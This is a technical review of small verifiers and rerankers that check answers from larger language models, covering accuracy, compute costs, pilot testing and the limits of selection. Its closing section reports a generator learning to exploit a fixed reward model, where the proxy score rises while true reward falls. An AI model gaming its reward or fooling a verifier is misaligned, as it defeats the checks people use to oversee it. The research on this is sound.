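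Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, as a reviewer of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from another developer. Claude wrote 30 pieces of code and text, which contained 150 planted errors. Gemini was no better at finding them than Claude reviewing in a fresh session. But different reviewers found partly different errors. One Claude review plus one from a different model found 56.7% of them, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. The test is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because Claude hadn't made the planted errors naturally. The records of Claude's reviews were also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

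Between two verifiers of similar ability, the one from a different family than the larger model is probably the better choice, but that difference doesn't justify using a much weaker verifier. A verifier from the same family can also work. The 1.7-billion-parameter selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained worked well on mathematics answers from larger models in its own family.

### Which tasks benefit

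Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT, a logic task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Gains were smaller on commonsense questions, graduate-level science and general academic knowledge. In those subjects, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Matrix multiplication also belongs in this group, because checking a product mostly means redoing the multiplication.

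Some of the largest gains were on sudoku and 3SAT, but these have limited practical use because a short program can check either kind of solution perfectly. The puzzles were also small, with 12 empty cells in each sudoku grid and at most eight variables in each 3SAT problem. Mathematics matters more, because a program can usually check only part of a solution.

Tasks that generators found easier also benefited more from a verifier in another family. Self-verification helped very little on any task, easy or hard.

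### Small verifiers that solve poorly but rank well

Both studies suggest that a poor solver will usually be a poor verifier, but there are apparent exceptions. The small reasoning model that Anjum tested could rarely write a correct database query, yet it ranked queries about as well as a much larger model. However, neither model clearly improved on having no verifier. The trained selector is a better example because it beat a majority vote on a larger generator's mathematics solutions.

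This is consistent with the two larger studies, which prompted general-purpose models to judge one answer at a time. The selector was trained to choose between answers and could compare all eight side by side. It only had to pick the one that looked best, without determining whether it was correct.

A small model can sometimes rank answers without being given the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier to choose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

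| What the verifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No verifier, one solution | 64.4% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% |
| Solution only | 66.1% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% |

Removing the question from the verifier's input reduced the 2.1-point gain by only 0.4 points. The verifier seems to have relied largely on whether the solution was complete and coherent. The question mattered more in another test, in which an 8-billion-parameter verifier chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter generator. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it. With the wrong question, it fell to 24.0%.

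Judging coherence is a reasonable strategy when wrong solutions contradict themselves or trail off. This explains how a model may rank solutions to a problem it can't solve. A verifier that relies on coherence should do badly with a strong generator, whose wrong solutions are usually coherent. These verifiers wrote no reasoning, so the results may not carry over fully to verifiers that do, but swapping the question is an easy test for any verifier.

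### Tests on newer generators

The models in both large studies are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer generators probably make errors that are harder to catch, but newer small verifiers are better at catching them, so the rates from these studies could be too high or too low for current models.

Some newer results support the finding about strong generators. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judge answers from seven generators. Three generators had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other four, including Grok-4, were much stronger. On all five benchmarks, the judges tended to do worse with the more accurate generators, mainly because they accepted more of those generators' wrong answers. The judges read each solution's working but gave their verdicts without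 reasoning first, so a reasoning verifier might do better.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. In school mathematics, they looked at wrong answers from Tulu3.1-8B that the judges had accepted when they saw no working. The judges' accuracy on these answers fell from 71.7% to 60.2% after the stage that trains the model on people's preferences. The researchers suggest that this training makes wrong solutions more fluent and removes clues to their errors. In mathematics, they made errors easier to catch by checking each solution against other samples and pointing out the inconsistencies. A reranker already has those other samples, so there is good reason to let the verifier compare them.

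Newer small verifiers can also perform much better than they do with their default prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested verifiers on proofs that models had written for olympiad-level problems and human experts had graded. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models did, but rejected valid proofs at nearly the same rate.

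The verifiers made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they repeated a proof's faulty argument and accepted it. At other times they filled in a missing step and accepted the proof as if it had been complete. One effective prompt made use of the second tendency by instructing the verifier to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

Naik and colleagues called the verifier 12 times on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight calls approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Verdicts were also more stable, with three repeated runs agreeing on 92.0% of proofs instead of 76.8%. Varying the prompt may therefore catch errors that repeating the same prompt would miss. But a 35-billion-parameter model is large for this purpose, and the proofs came from 2025 collections, so the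 models that wrote them were older than the verifiers.

Neither study had the verifier choose from a pool of answers. The closest evidence comes from Guan and Du's tests with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as generators, in which smaller verifiers did slightly worse than a majority vote on one task and clearly better on another. We can't tell from published results whether a particular small verifier will help with a current generator, so it is worth measuring directly.

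### Running a pilot

A pilot needs questions from the real workload, answers from the generator in use, and a reliable way to label those answers. About 600 questions with eight answers each is a reasonable size. The first 200 questions can be used to choose the verifier, prompt, and selection rule, leaving 400 for the final test.

The main comparison is between the verifier's choices and a majority vote on the same pools, or a single answer where voting is impossible. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two methods is right, and n is the number of test questions, the margin of error on the difference is roughly:

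$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the methods differ on a tenth of the questions, the margin of error is about 3 points with 400 questions. A 5-point improvement would be clear, but detecting a 1-point improvement would take nearly 4,000 questions. With a very strong generator, most pools will contain only correct answers, so the pilot can't use them to evaluate the verifier. It is then better to add harder questions from the same workload until at least 100 pools contain both correct and wrong answers.

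The pilot can proceed in this order:

1. Calculate pass@1, the accuracy of a majority vote and pass@8 before running any verifier. If pass@8 is only two points above the vote, even a perfect verifier can gain only two points.
2. Run two or three candidate verifiers, including one from a different family. Models with similar overall scores can behave very differently. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.
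3. Measure the true positive rate, true negative rate and within-question AUROC, along with the gain averaged over questions. Report them separately for easy, medium and hard questions.
4. Give the verifier the same solutions with the wrong questions. If it chooses almost as well as before, it is probably judging coherence, and its performance may drop when the generator improves.
5. Fix the selection rule, then compare it with the majority vote on the 400 test questions.

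Balanced accuracy can be a poor basis for choosing between verifiers. A verifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 68% has a balanced accuracy of 79%, and one with rates of 70% and 90% has a balanced accuracy of 80%. When half of the answers are correct, 74% of the answers accepted by the first verifier are correct, compared with 87.5% for the second. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes a more suitable target for checking proofs, which is to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. A reranker can often use a higher limit, because it needs to keep only one correct answer from the pool.

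If the pilot combines several verifiers, it has to allow for the mistakes they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose the voting method before applying it to new data.

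The results may show that the verifier helps only on questions of medium difficulty. A deployed system has no answer key, but it can estimate difficulty from how much the sampled answers disagree. Zhou and colleagues did this with the following score, where p_j is the share of K samples that give answer j:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log K}$$

The score is 0 when all the samples agree and 1 when they all differ. If eight samples give four different answers, with counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the score is about 0.58. When the researchers calculated it from eight answers by a 3-billion-parameter model, their main findings about difficulty still held. A system could call the verifier only when the score is in the range where the pilot found a benefit.

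Dropping the verifier makes sense if its within-question AUROC is close to 0.5 or if it doesn't clearly beat a majority vote on the test questions. If its lead is smaller than the margin of error, a larger pilot is justified only if an improvement of that size would be worth having. Before giving up, pairwise comparison or a trained selector is worth trying on the questions set aside for tuning. A verifier that passes needs retesting whenever the generator changes, starting with its true negative rate.

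## Whether the verifier's reasoning is worth its cost

A verifier that improves on a majority vote can still be a poor use of computation, because the generator could have used the same computation to produce more answers.

### Counting the cost

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose a generator with P_G parameters writes N answers of T_A tokens each. A verifier with P_V parameters reads each answer and writes K critiques of T_C tokens. The total is roughly:

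$$C = 2N\left[P_G T_A + P_V (T_A + K T_C)\right]$$

The first term covers the answers and the second covers the checking. The formula ignores the question's length and assumes the system processes each answer once and reuses that work for all K critiques.

A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier can process about 47 tokens with the computation a 70-billion-parameter generator needs for one.

| What the verifier writes about each answer | Added cost | Same cost in extra answers |
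|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a score | 2% | 0.2 |
| One critique of 2,000 tokens | 6% | 0.5 |
| 8 critiques of 2,000 tokens | 36% | 2.9 |
| 32 critiques of 2,000 tokens | 139% | 11 |
| 32 critiques of 8,000 tokens | 551% | 44 |

One critique per answer takes so little compute that almost any gain over a majority vote justifies it. With 32 critiques per answer, the fair comparison is a majority vote among 19 answers instead of eight, since that uses about the same compute. Checking an answer takes as much compute as generating it once the verifier writes about 46,000 tokens. A verifier reaches that total with 23 critiques of 2,000 tokens each, or with about six if it is a reasoning model that uses 8,000 tokens per critique.

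The share of compute that verification adds depends as much on the number of tokens each model processes as on the model sizes. If the generator reasons for 16,000 tokens and the verifier reads only a 1,000-token final solution, 32 critiques of 2,000 tokens each add 9%. But some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the generator uses 15 billion parameters per token and writes 1,000-token answers, the same 32 critiques take 6.5 times as much compute as the answer.

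### Critiques against a larger vote

Singhi and colleagues compared the two ways of using computation, with models of the same size as generator and verifier. They estimated the computation for S solutions with V critiques each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. Their trained verifiers wrote critiques up to twice as long as the solutions, so a solution with 32 critiques took up to 65 times as much computation as a solution alone.

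The trained Llama verifier needed a quarter as many solutions to match a majority vote, but the vote was better at low budgets when both used equal computation. The table gives budgets as multiples of the computation at which voting reached its best accuracy.

| Model in both roles | Test | Budget to match the vote | Budget for a larger gain | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
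| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| QwQ, 32 billion, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, prompted | GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |

Critiques eventually overtake voting because voting stops improving. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions. Beyond that point, the gains from critiques over voting are mostly small, and the test sets are small too. A 3.8% gain on 128 MATH problems is at most five problems, and a 2.5% gain on 64 GPQA questions is fewer than two. The hardest MATH problems benefited most, with critiques solving up to 30% more of them than voting.

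These compute budgets would be much lower for a small verifier. With the 70-billion and 1.5-billion pair, a solution with 32 critiques takes about 2.4 times as much compute as a solution alone, rather than 65 times. If the 128× budget in the first row covered 32 critiques per solution, it would shrink to about 5×. This assumes that the small verifier judges the large generator's answers as well as the Llama verifier judged answers from its own model, but strong generators' errors are harder to catch.

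Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between solutions and critiques. They tried up to 128 solutions and 128 critiques per solution, found the best combination at each budget, and fitted curves to the results. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many critiques of each. For the other two models they tested, the best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of critiques. A verifier that needs less compute per critique should shift the starting balance towards critiques.

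### A small scorer that writes nothing

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning generator. They built the verifier from the small reasoning model that Anjum had used to grade database queries, replacing its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small network that outputs a score.

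The verifier's training data contained one solution to each problem from each of ten reasoning models, including the generator. It excluded problems on which all ten solutions were right or all were wrong, which left 11,420 sets of ten solutions. The training loss pushed the scores of correct solutions above those of wrong ones. The verifier read only the final solutions, because including the generator's long reasoning made the verifier's choices worse.

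They tested the highest score, a score-weighted vote, and a rule that subtracts a penalty for rare answers from each final answer's average score:

$$\text{value}(a) = \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here n_a is the number of solutions that reach answer a. A large α turns the rule into a majority vote, and with α = 0 the rule uses only the average score. Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5, but the right value depends on the scale of the scores. In the eight-solution pool from the section on selection, the correct answer A had three solutions averaging 0.62, and the wrong answer C had one solution scoring 0.95. The rule returns C when α is 0.5 and A when α is 1.

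The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per question.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with rarity penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

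The verifier's top choice scored lower than the vote on three of the four tests, while both mixtures scored higher than the vote on all four. The margins are small. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so 2.5 points is less than one question. Still, scoring added only 2% to the computation.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues had found that weighting votes by reward-model scores made voting less accurate on AIME 2025. One likely reason for the difference is that Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier on answers from the same generator whose answers it would score.

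They then compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator. Heimdall's scores also went through a rule that penalised rare answers. The table gives the average cost per AIME 2025 question when the generator writes 32 solutions to each.

| Task | Operations (×10¹⁵) | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 20 | 24 minutes |
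| Scoring them with the 1.5-billion verifier | 0.4 | 1.7 seconds |
| Writing two Heimdall critiques of each | 62 | 57 minutes |

The times differ even more than the operation counts, because a model can process all of a solution's tokens in parallel but has to write a critique one token at a time.

With two critiques per solution, Heimdall overtook the mixtures at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes per question. By the published timings, that is enough for about 30 solutions with the small scorer or about seven with Heimdall, so the critiques were informative enough to make seven solutions as useful as 30. With only one critique per solution, Heimdall stayed behind at every budget tested.

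The paper's largest reported advantage for the small scorer, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, depends heavily on the time budget. At that budget, Heimdall could judge only two solutions. With two more minutes it could judge four, and the gap fell to 2.8 points.

The verifier that reasons in this comparison is also about 21 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. If a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier wrote critiques as long as Heimdall's, each round would add only about 7% to the compute used to generate the solutions. That wouldn't rule it out, but it's unclear whether its critiques would choose answers better than the plain scores do.

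### Still smaller rankers

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, trained a lightweight scorer called EORM. It reads a question and a solution, then outputs one number, which they call an energy, and the system returns the solution with the lowest energy. For every pair of a correct solution y₊ and a wrong solution y₋ to the same question, the training loss is:

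$$\log\left(1 + e^{E(y_+) - E(y_-)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal and 0.05 when the correct solution's energy is 3 lower. The loss requires only right-or-wrong labels, not critiques or step labels.

EORM reached 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH by choosing among 256 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The base model scored 76.6% and 28.9%. But the comparisons on these two tests don't include a majority vote over the same 256 solutions, so they don't show how much the scorer added. Sampling 256 solutions also takes a lot of compute, no matter how little the scorer uses.

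A second test used 64 solutions per question from four sets of problems outside the training data. The method with the closest score was TTRL, which trains the generator using its own majority votes as labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, EORM averaged 74.3% and TTRL 73.5%, and both scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. EORM's advantage over the consensus of the generator's own answers therefore seems slight, although EORM avoids retraining the generator.

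Such rankers are easiest to justify when a system handles many similar questions and already has labelled solutions. Lee and colleagues found that written reasoning helps more on unfamiliar subjects.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

Someone without enough labels to train a scorer can combine existing scorers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with a method called Weaver. They used 33 openly available reward models and language models prompted as judges, each with about 8 to 72 billion parameters, to choose among 100 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

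Simply averaging the scores works poorly because the verifiers differ so much. The best chose a correct answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst. Weights learned from labels for the whole test beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, but methods that learned weights from only 1% of the labels lost about 20% in accuracy.

Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first converts every score to a Yes or No and discards verifiers that seem uninformative. The labelled 1%, sometimes only five to ten questions, supplies p, the share of answers that are correct. Weaver then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once it is known whether an answer is correct. It follows that, for any two verifiers i and j:

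$$P(\text{both Yes}) - P(i\text{ Yes})\,P(j\text{ Yes}) = p(1-p)\,J_i J_j$$

Here J is a verifier's true positive rate plus its true negative rate, minus 1. It also determined verifier gain. Two good verifiers agree with each other far more often than chance, while a verifier that guesses agrees with any other no more often than chance.

Suppose half of the answers are correct. Verifiers 1 and 2 both accept an answer 7.5 percentage points more often than chance would predict. For verifiers 1 and 3 the excess is 3 points, and for verifiers 2 and 3 it is 2.5 points. The first verifier's quality then follows without a single further label, assuming it does better than chance:

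$$J_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.075 \times 0.03}{0.025 \times 0.25}} = 0.6$$

If verifier 1 accepts 60% of all answers, its true positive rate must be 90% and its true negative rate 70%. A Yes from it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a No divides them by 7. Weaver estimates all the verifiers' rates jointly, combines their verdicts this way and returns the answer most likely to be correct.

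| Method, choosing among 100 answers | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

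Weaver recovered 82% of the headroom on average, compared with 16% for the majority vote, even though different verifiers often make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes break the independence assumption, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less, partly for this reason. They also tried fitting separate weights to groups of questions sorted by the share of correct answers in the pool, but a deployed system wouldn't know that share.

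Only part of this evidence concerns small verifiers. In a separate test, verifiers with 8 billion parameters or fewer judged answers from an 8-billion-parameter generator, and average accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for a majority vote. Even in that test, the verifiers were not much smaller than the generator.

The full system uses a lot of computation: 35.35 exaFLOPs per question on GPQA Diamond (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). The 400-million-parameter model that learned to reproduce its scores reduced this to 1.01, a 97% reduction. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a 99.97% reduction for verification. The two percentages are consistent if both totals include about one exaFLOP for generating the answers. Checking would then have taken roughly 34 times as much computation as answering with the ensemble, and less than 1% as much with the small model.

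The small model was trained on 80% of the data from each benchmark and tested on the remaining 20%, so its measured accuracy applies to questions much like those it had seen. Running the ensemble on the training questions also takes a large, fixed amount of compute, which makes sense for a service that will answer many more questions of the same kind.

### Using a larger verifier less often

A system can also save money by using an expensive verifier only on the answers that need it. In the earlier example, having a 70-billion-parameter verifier write a 2,000-token critique of each of the eight answers would cost three times as much as generating the answers. If the small verifier chose two finalists and the large one critiqued only those, verification would cost about 80% as much as generating the answers. This works only if at least one finalist is correct.

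Dughmi and colleagues study a version of this in which the system samples answers, scores them using few resources, and uses the scores to choose which ones to submit to a reliable but more resource-intensive check, such as hidden software tests. It stops when an answer passes. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues use a single generative verifier that switches between quick and slow checking. They used reinforcement learning to make the quick mode more reliable. This kind of training reduces the compute spent on reasoning, because a verifier with reliable short critiques needs fewer long ones.

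Some systems check solutions while the generator is still writing them. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this is worthwhile. At each check, the verifier scores the partial solutions and the system keeps the best. The generator extends each of these on its own until just before the next check, then writes several alternative next steps. Checking after every step is called beam search, and checking only finished solutions is called best-of-N.

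Checking every three steps gave the best accuracy on MATH-500 when a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier guided a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that checking every step needed to reach 87.5%. A weaker 3-billion-parameter generator did best on MATH-500 with a check after every step. Harder MATH problems also needed more frequent checks. On AIME, however, all the generator-verifier pairs tended to do better with fewer checks once the computation budget was moderate or large.

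Most of the saving comes from the generator writing fewer steps. With four alternatives at each check, it writes four steps for every one kept if the system checks after every step, but only two if it checks after every third. Skipping checks did little harm, because scores often barely changed from one step to the next.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, checking every step, with a 7-billion-parameter one checking every second step. The small verifier did better at low compute budgets, but the larger one had higher peak performance. None of these verifiers wrote critiques. Writing them would add compute to each check, which is a further reason to check less often.

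Evaluating all the answers together also reduces the number of critiques. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter selector that reasons once about all eight answers instead of once about each. If it processes 8,000 tokens and generates 4,000, it adds less than 4% to the compute a 70-billion-parameter generator uses to produce eight 1,000-token answers.

### The cheapest adequate method

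| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A program can check the answer fully | Run the program, with no verifier |
| The generator is nearly always right, or nearly always wrong | One answer, with no verifier |
| Final answers can be matched, and voting still improves with more of them | A larger majority vote |
| Voting has levelled off, and labelled answers from this generator exist | A vote weighted by a discriminative scorer of 1 or 2 billion parameters |
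| Voting has levelled off, and few labels exist for this subject | A small reasoning verifier, with one critique per answer or one reading of the whole pool |
| Answers are programs or essays, which can't be put to a vote | A trained scorer if one suits the task, otherwise a small reasoning verifier |
| The verifier's verdicts vary from run to run, and the questions are hard and valuable | Several critiques per answer, or a larger verifier for the finalists |
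| Few labels, several existing scorers and a large volume of similar questions | Weaver, distilled into a small scorer |
| A strong generator writes long solutions in steps | A small step scorer, checking every two or three steps |

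## Sampling more answers and training on the score

A system with spare compute can sample more answers to each question and use the verifier to choose among them, or it can train the generator on the verifier's scores. Both methods favour answers the verifier scores highly, including wrong answers it overrates. A larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer, so a verifier error that rarely matters among eight answers can decide the outcome among a thousand.

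### A ceiling for Yes-or-No verdicts

Suppose a system samples answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. Each attempt has the same chance of being correct and the same chance of being wrong but accepted, so however many attempts the system makes, its accuracy on that question can't exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of programming problems. The verifier was each problem's original short list of tests, and a much longer list was used to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker generators were wrong more often. For several models, accuracy among accepted programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could have made them match it. Most of the effect came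 from problems with poor tests.

This is consistent with the finding that verifiers miss more of a strong generator's errors. A weak generator makes many more errors, so more of them can get through even if the verifier rejects a larger share. In the two cases worked through earlier, the verifier missed far more of the stronger generator's errors, but that generator's accepted answers were still more often correct.

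If the system can return no answer, extra attempts can do harm. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time on 200 easy questions and 5% of the time on 200 hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 23 | 147 |
| 2 | 207 | 40 | 167 |
| 10 | 250 | 109 | 141 |
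| No limit | 264 | 136 | 128 |

The first two attempts settle nearly all the easy questions. Later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where about two-thirds of accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. At lower penalties, the best limit varied a lot between model families, and they could not explain why. A reranker that must always return something doesn't face this trade-off, since an accepted answer is still more likely to be correct than a rejected one, but the ceiling still applies to it.

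### What a graded score can gain

With graded scores, a larger pool can keep improving the result, because the top score keeps rising. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out the gain for a simple case. Let G be an answer's true quality and S its score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, quality splits into two parts:

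$$G = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Z is the part of quality that the score doesn't reflect, and it is independent of S. The system chooses by score alone, so its choice carries no information about Z, which still averages zero for the chosen answer. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_N)]$$

If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 16 answers is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and a score that tracked quality perfectly would always pick it. Picking by a score that correlates with quality at r = 0.5 gains half as much, about 0.88 standard deviations.

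| Answers sampled | Gain with r = 1 | Gain with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The maximum grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). With r = 0.5, it would take about 2,900 answers to match what a perfect score achieves with 16. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 in a pool of 16 gains almost as much as enlarging the pool to 100, so improving the verifier is often a better use of resources than sampling more answers.

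The relevant correlation is measured among answers to the same question, because the system chooses between those answers. The formula is only a guide, since real answers are usually either right or wrong and their quality doesn't follow a bell curve. Selection depends on the order of the scores, and Reddy M and Karmakar got much better predictions from a version based on rank correlation. On 21 programming problems with real language-model judges, its median error was 4%, compared with 79% for the version based on ordinary correlation.

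### Why real scores can do worse

The formula predicts that a larger pool of answers always helps, if only a little. This prediction assumes that the score is equally informative at every level, but real scores may be least informative among the highest-scoring answers.

Suppose one answer in 200 contains an error that the verifier misses, and the verifier always scores these answers at 0.99, while correct answers score at most 0.95. The chance that a pool contains at least one such answer is about 4% for a pool of eight, 39% for 100, and 99% for 1,000. The system returns such an answer whenever one is present, so the largest pool would almost always give a wrong result, even if score and quality were highly correlated across all the answers.

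A verifier's errors can also be more systematic. Suppose the right answer is 10, the generator's answers scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the verifier prefers answers close to 13. The answer it picks from four samples will be near 10 on average, which is an improvement, but the one it picks from several thousand will be near 13, further from the truth than a typical first attempt.

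Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a model of this kind mathematically. They found that more samples always help if the judge's target is close enough to the truth, but if it is too far away, the error grows beyond a certain number of samples. They then looked for this behaviour on school-mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate the answers. When a Mistral model judged the answers with a simple prompt, accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and then declined. When the judge was a verifier trained to check mathematical steps, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. Both judges had 7 billion parameters, so the difference came from how well they suited the task.

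Their analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to select less aggressively. Instead of always taking the top score, the system picks answer i with a probability that depends on its score:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

With the temperature T near zero, this is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very high T it is a random pick. In both the theory and the experiments, an intermediate temperature worked best with an imperfect judge, and the best temperature was lower when the judge was better. Choosing T requires labelled answers, as does choosing a threshold for filtering.

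### Measured curves

Reddy M and Karmakar tested much larger pools on artificial tasks, where a program had to turn given inputs into given outputs. A simple statistical model scored candidate programs by their surface features. A program's true quality was the share of outputs it got right when run. In the smaller task, the true quality of the programs the model selected peaked near 512 candidates and then fell, reaching 0.10 at 2,048. Selecting by running the programs reached 0.83 with 2,048 candidates.

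Sampling more candidates can eventually make a verifier's choices worse, but this isn't inevitable. In a task with about ten billion possible programs, the quality of a simple verifier's choices levelled off. It was 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could be chance. A stronger verifier was still improving at 4,096 candidates, where it reached 0.357.

They also ran a test with current language models, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs and two judges scored them without running them. With Haiku itself as the judge, the chosen programs achieved 84% of the quality of perfect selection in pools of two, and 73% in pools of 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 86% and 82%, a drop that could be chance. The share can fall without the chosen programs getting worse, because perfect selection improves as the pool grows and the judge may not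 keep up. Neither judge was smaller than the generator. With a smaller judge, the share would probably have fallen more.

Ordinary sampling produced some overrated answers. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the samples included a program that passed at most a fifth of the tests but that Haiku scored at 0.8 or more. The researchers also asked a model to write subtly wrong programs, but most of them were correct, so this test provides little evidence of how well the judges would resist deliberate deception.

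The pools in these tests were usually much larger than 8 or 16. Someone planning a large pool can check for the problem by taking random subsets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers from a labelled pilot and plotting selected accuracy against pool size. If selected accuracy has levelled off while pass@N is still rising, the verifier is limiting accuracy.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Training the generator on the scores affects every future answer, not just the choice among existing ones. It also makes the verifier's errors matter more, because training makes overrated answers more common, while selection can only pick those the generator already produces. A generator trained long enough against a fixed verifier may learn to exploit its errors. In an experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, the score from a fixed reward model kept rising during training while the reward measured by running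 the programs fell by 90%. Retraining the reward model on true results for a tenth of the outputs kept the measured reward six times higher than with the fixed model.

Many scores also provide no training signal. GRPO, the method that trained the AgentV-RL verifier, can train the generator too. It learns from differences in reward among answers to the same question, so if all eight answers get a Yes, the generator can't learn which one to imitate.

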